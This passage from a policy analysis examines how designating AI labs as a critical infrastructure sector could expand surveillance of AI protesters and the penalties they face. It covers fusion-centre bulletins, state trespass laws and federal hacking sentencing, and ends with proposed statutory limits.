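Labs already monitor protests without a designation. In a 2025 podcast, an Anthropic security manager described how Samdesk, a risk-detection company it uses, gave about an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest near a travelling executive. Anthropic's staff chose another route and a service entrance. That was ordinary caution, but an Anthropic job advertisement from August 2026 is more troubling because it listed "activism" with terrorism, crime and foreign states among the threats that a new intelligence specialist would track and investigate.

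Anthropic also reports threats to police departments around the country. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and the newspaper found that the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported. In one case, according to the San Francisco Standard, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking.

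Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" policing, but a company that ignored such a message would be reckless, and the constitution doesn't protect a genuine threat of violence. His stronger criticism is that Anthropic, citing its own policy, refused to show the police the messages, so they couldn't check the accusation. The company did not respond to his request for comment.

Private intelligence firms also contribute to the loop. In March 2025 the RANE Network offered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the power grid, a tailored report on "anti-technology sector sentiment", according to documents that Boguslaw obtained for a separate article. One proposed topic was how more regulatory scrutiny might affect technology companies, a commercial concern that has little to do with security. Boguslaw doesn't report that the commission bought it. Liferaft, a subsidiary of the security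 company Securitas, analysed thousands of posts about AI executives and data centres for a report in July 2026. Its analysts said they watch for a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric" because that is how movements organise, but lawful campaigns also begin with such a shift.

### The leaked assessments

The clearest evidence of how analysts use such material is a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, the fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. It predates ARI's proposal by eight months. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) reports that the analysts concluded violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, while admitting that they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the area. Their evidence included a Facebook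 meme about sabotage and an anarchist blog post that borrowed its call for a holy war on AI from the novel *Dune*.

The bulletin's list of warning signs matters more than its examples. The analysts listed vandalism alongside "disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts and protests, and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. A resident who complained about a bill at a public meeting would fit the last sign. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, according to a Gallup poll cited by The Intercept, so the signs would apply to a large part of the public.

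A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, replied that the centre respects lawful protest and that its assessments are meant to raise awareness, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". That is a fair description of the purpose of such bulletins, but it doesn't explain why the analysts listed boycotts as signs of an increased threat.

The Intercept says that Wired reported in May 2026 on similar notices from other local intelligence centres about "anti-tech extremism", and that journalists had obtained one on data centres from the US Capitol Police. Boguslaw describes Wired's findings more strongly, saying that the FBI and DHS use the category to target protected speech whether or not anybody intends a crime. The Philadelphia bulletin shows analysts treating lawful speech as a warning sign, which is serious, but it doesn't show them opening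 investigations into the speakers.

Federal leaders have meanwhile cast opposition to AI as foreign. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reports that President Trump posted in September that the opposition was a treasonous conspiracy with its origins in China. Two days later the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The department named no protests, so only the timing links its warning to AI. The underlying 1938 law covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. It doesn't cover someone who opposes a data centre for their own reasons, even if China would also like it cancelled.

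### Violence against AI companies and their supporters

Police do have real violence to investigate. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. The same month someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a pattern of such incidents by people across the political spectrum.

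These attacks justify watching for threats against particular people and buildings, but they are weak grounds for watching movements. Hundreds of people marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in San Francisco in July 2026, and Boguslaw points out that their lawful protest would fit the criteria of all three private firms whose products he examined. An analyst who spends the week on such a march has less time to look for someone preparing an attack.

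### What a designation would add to the monitoring

Fusion centres already monitor threats to critical infrastructure, and data centres already belong to designated sectors. The centres also track protest movements unrelated to infrastructure. The Intercept notes that they have issued warnings about Black Lives Matter as well as about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 pipelines. Fusion centres could therefore monitor protests against AI labs even without a new sector.

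Giving AI labs their own critical infrastructure sector could make it easier to use the status against protesters and critics. Under duties Congress set in 2021, each sector's lead agency must help companies identify their "intelligence needs and priorities", in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. This is the closest the law comes to Boguslaw's claim that companies would shape what counts as a threat. CISA already owes that duty to the information technology sector, where the labs compete for attention with thousands of other companies. In a sector of their own, labs would have a much larger say. If they asked for intelligence on foreign spies, the duty would work as its supporters hope, but nothing in it stops them from asking about protest groups.

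Designation could also help keep reports on protesters secret. The 2002 law that shields voluntary submissions to DHS from disclosure covers information about threatened interference with critical infrastructure. A lab could argue that a report on a planned blockade qualifies, and designation would strengthen its case. If that argument succeeded, a protester named in the report could not obtain it through a freedom of information request and would have little chance of correcting a mistake. In 2010, public disclosure of reports on campaigners against fracking and others led Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, to apologise. The reports came from a private firm hired by the state's homeland security office.

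### State laws on trespass and disruption

Boguslaw's argument is about surveillance. A separate objection is that critical infrastructure status can turn a minor offence into a felony. State legislators began writing such laws in earnest after the 2016 protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Under Oklahoma's 2017 law, which Pocket Law reproduces, simple trespass at a listed facility is a misdemeanour with up to six months in jail, but it becomes a felony if the trespasser meant to damage the facility or to "impede or inhibit" its operations.

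Bolts' *A Weapon by the State to Silence Our Voices* reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where state legislators and corporate lobbyists draft model bills, turned the Oklahoma law into a template. Greenpeace, which campaigns against these laws and was being sued by a pipeline company, counted 23 states with some form of them by early 2025. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *US Protest Law Tracker* lists 61 anti-protest laws of every kind since January 2017.

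The penalties are much heavier than for ordinary trespass. In Florida, entering posted private property usually carries at most 60 days in jail, but entering posted critical infrastructure carries up to five years. Arkansas allows up to 20 years for purposely causing any amount of damage to it. In Alabama, a trespasser who interferes with operations faces one to ten years, and a 2022 amendment extended the law to nonprofit organisations, which could make a group liable for a protest it helped to organise.

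Some of these laws probably cover data centres already. The definition in the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 507* (2024) includes "data network facilities" and any site where a listed facility is under construction, so it could apply to people protesting inside a half-built data centre. A 2018 Wyoming bill named data centres and would have fined organisations up to $100,000 for sponsoring an action, as the Associated Press' *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature* reported. The governor vetoed the bill.

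ALEC posted a new draft in 2026, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, which also names data centres. It would make unauthorised entry a misdemeanour but defacement a felony, so painting a slogan on a data centre wall could bring a felony charge. However, protest and civil disobedience would not by themselves prove terrorist intent, and a person who unknowingly gave protesters lodging or transport would not be liable. The draft was not official ALEC policy when it was posted, and it has no legal force unless a state passes it.

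Whether a federal AI sector would affect these penalties depends on how each law defines its terms.

| Law | Conduct punished | Definition of critical infrastructure | What a federal AI sector would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Unauthorised entry | State list, including data network facilities | Nothing |
| Texas | Entry that knowingly interrupts operations | State list | Nothing |
| Montana | Trespass | Federal wording, then a fixed list of facilities | Nothing |
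| Alabama | Unauthorised entry, with more for interference | Federal wording, then an open-ended list | Prosecutors could cite it |
| ALEC draft | Entry, damage, sabotage, hacking | Broad wording, a list, and a state agency's power to add to it | It could help justify adding labs |
| Federal sentencing guidelines | Hacking | Their own definition, with examples | Prosecutors could cite it |

None of these definitions refers to the president's list of sectors. The Montana Legislature's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) copies the 2001 federal definition almost word for word, but covers only the facilities it names. According to CounselStack, Alabama's list "includes, but is not limited to" its examples. A prosecutor there could cite a designation as evidence that a lab's office is vital to the country, though judges usually read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

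States have widened their definitions of critical infrastructure without federal prompting. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) added oil fields, drinking water systems and sewage plants, and made unauthorised entry of an oil field one of the crimes that can support a terrorism charge. State legislators could already do the same for AI labs. Federal designation would give them a good argument for it, and during the pandemic states readily borrowed federal categories when they wanted to.

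Prosecutors seldom need a conviction for these laws to have an effect. According to the Brennan Center, a week after Louisiana passed its 2018 law, the authorities charged opponents of the Bayou Bridge pipeline who had been boating on public waters beside it. The district attorney did not drop the charges until 2021. A lawyer at ICNL told Bolts that the threat of a long sentence pushes some defendants to plead guilty even when they believe they are innocent.

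### The federal penalty for hacking

Federal law has no general crime of trespassing on critical infrastructure, and a presidential memorandum cannot create one. The federal penalty that uses the term is for hacking. Under the sentencing guidelines, judges calculate an offence level that corresponds to a range of months in prison. The level rises by two if the crime involved a computer used to run critical infrastructure. For a first offender at level 20, that raises the range from 33–41 months to 41–51 months. If the hacker substantially disrupted critical infrastructure, the level rises by six and cannot be lower than 24, where the range starts at 51 months.

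The guidelines define critical infrastructure in terms close to the 2001 definition, and their examples include power, water, banking and telecommunications, but not AI. A designation would help a prosecutor argue that a lab's systems qualify, although the guidelines only advise judges. This would mostly affect spies and criminals. It would affect activists only if they broke the computer crime law, for example by flooding a chatbot with traffic to force it offline.

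### Limits that would answer the objection

Existing limits have gaps. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except in authorised law enforcement work. A federal regulation bars fusion centres that receive certain grants from keeping intelligence files on a person without reasonable suspicion of a crime, but it probably doesn't apply to analysts who write about a movement's posts without building files on named people.

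In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) proposes broader measures. He asks Congress to require meaningful judicial oversight of surveillance and to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed such a ban on purchases in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it did not become law. The testimony concerns AI and surveillance generally, and the proposals would help critics of AI whether or not labs were designated a critical infrastructure sector.

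A designation could include its own narrower limits. The memorandum could confine the sector's intelligence requests to foreign states, insiders, sabotage and specific threats of violence. Companies could still report a man who said he had a rifle and a target, but they would not submit information about lawful protests, boycotts or criticism, and officials who received it anyway would delete it. DHS could deny confidentiality to any submission about a protest, and an inspector general could publish the number of reports that named private citizens. These limits would take away almost none of the labs' protection against state attackers, because a list of people who dislike data centres does not help guard model weights.

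These limits would do little unless Congress put them in a statute, because a president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as sign it, and the current president has called opposition to AI treasonous. Congress could also make the limits a condition of DHS funding for fusion centres. They would then apply to bulletins like Philadelphia's, which limits written only for an AI sector would not cover.
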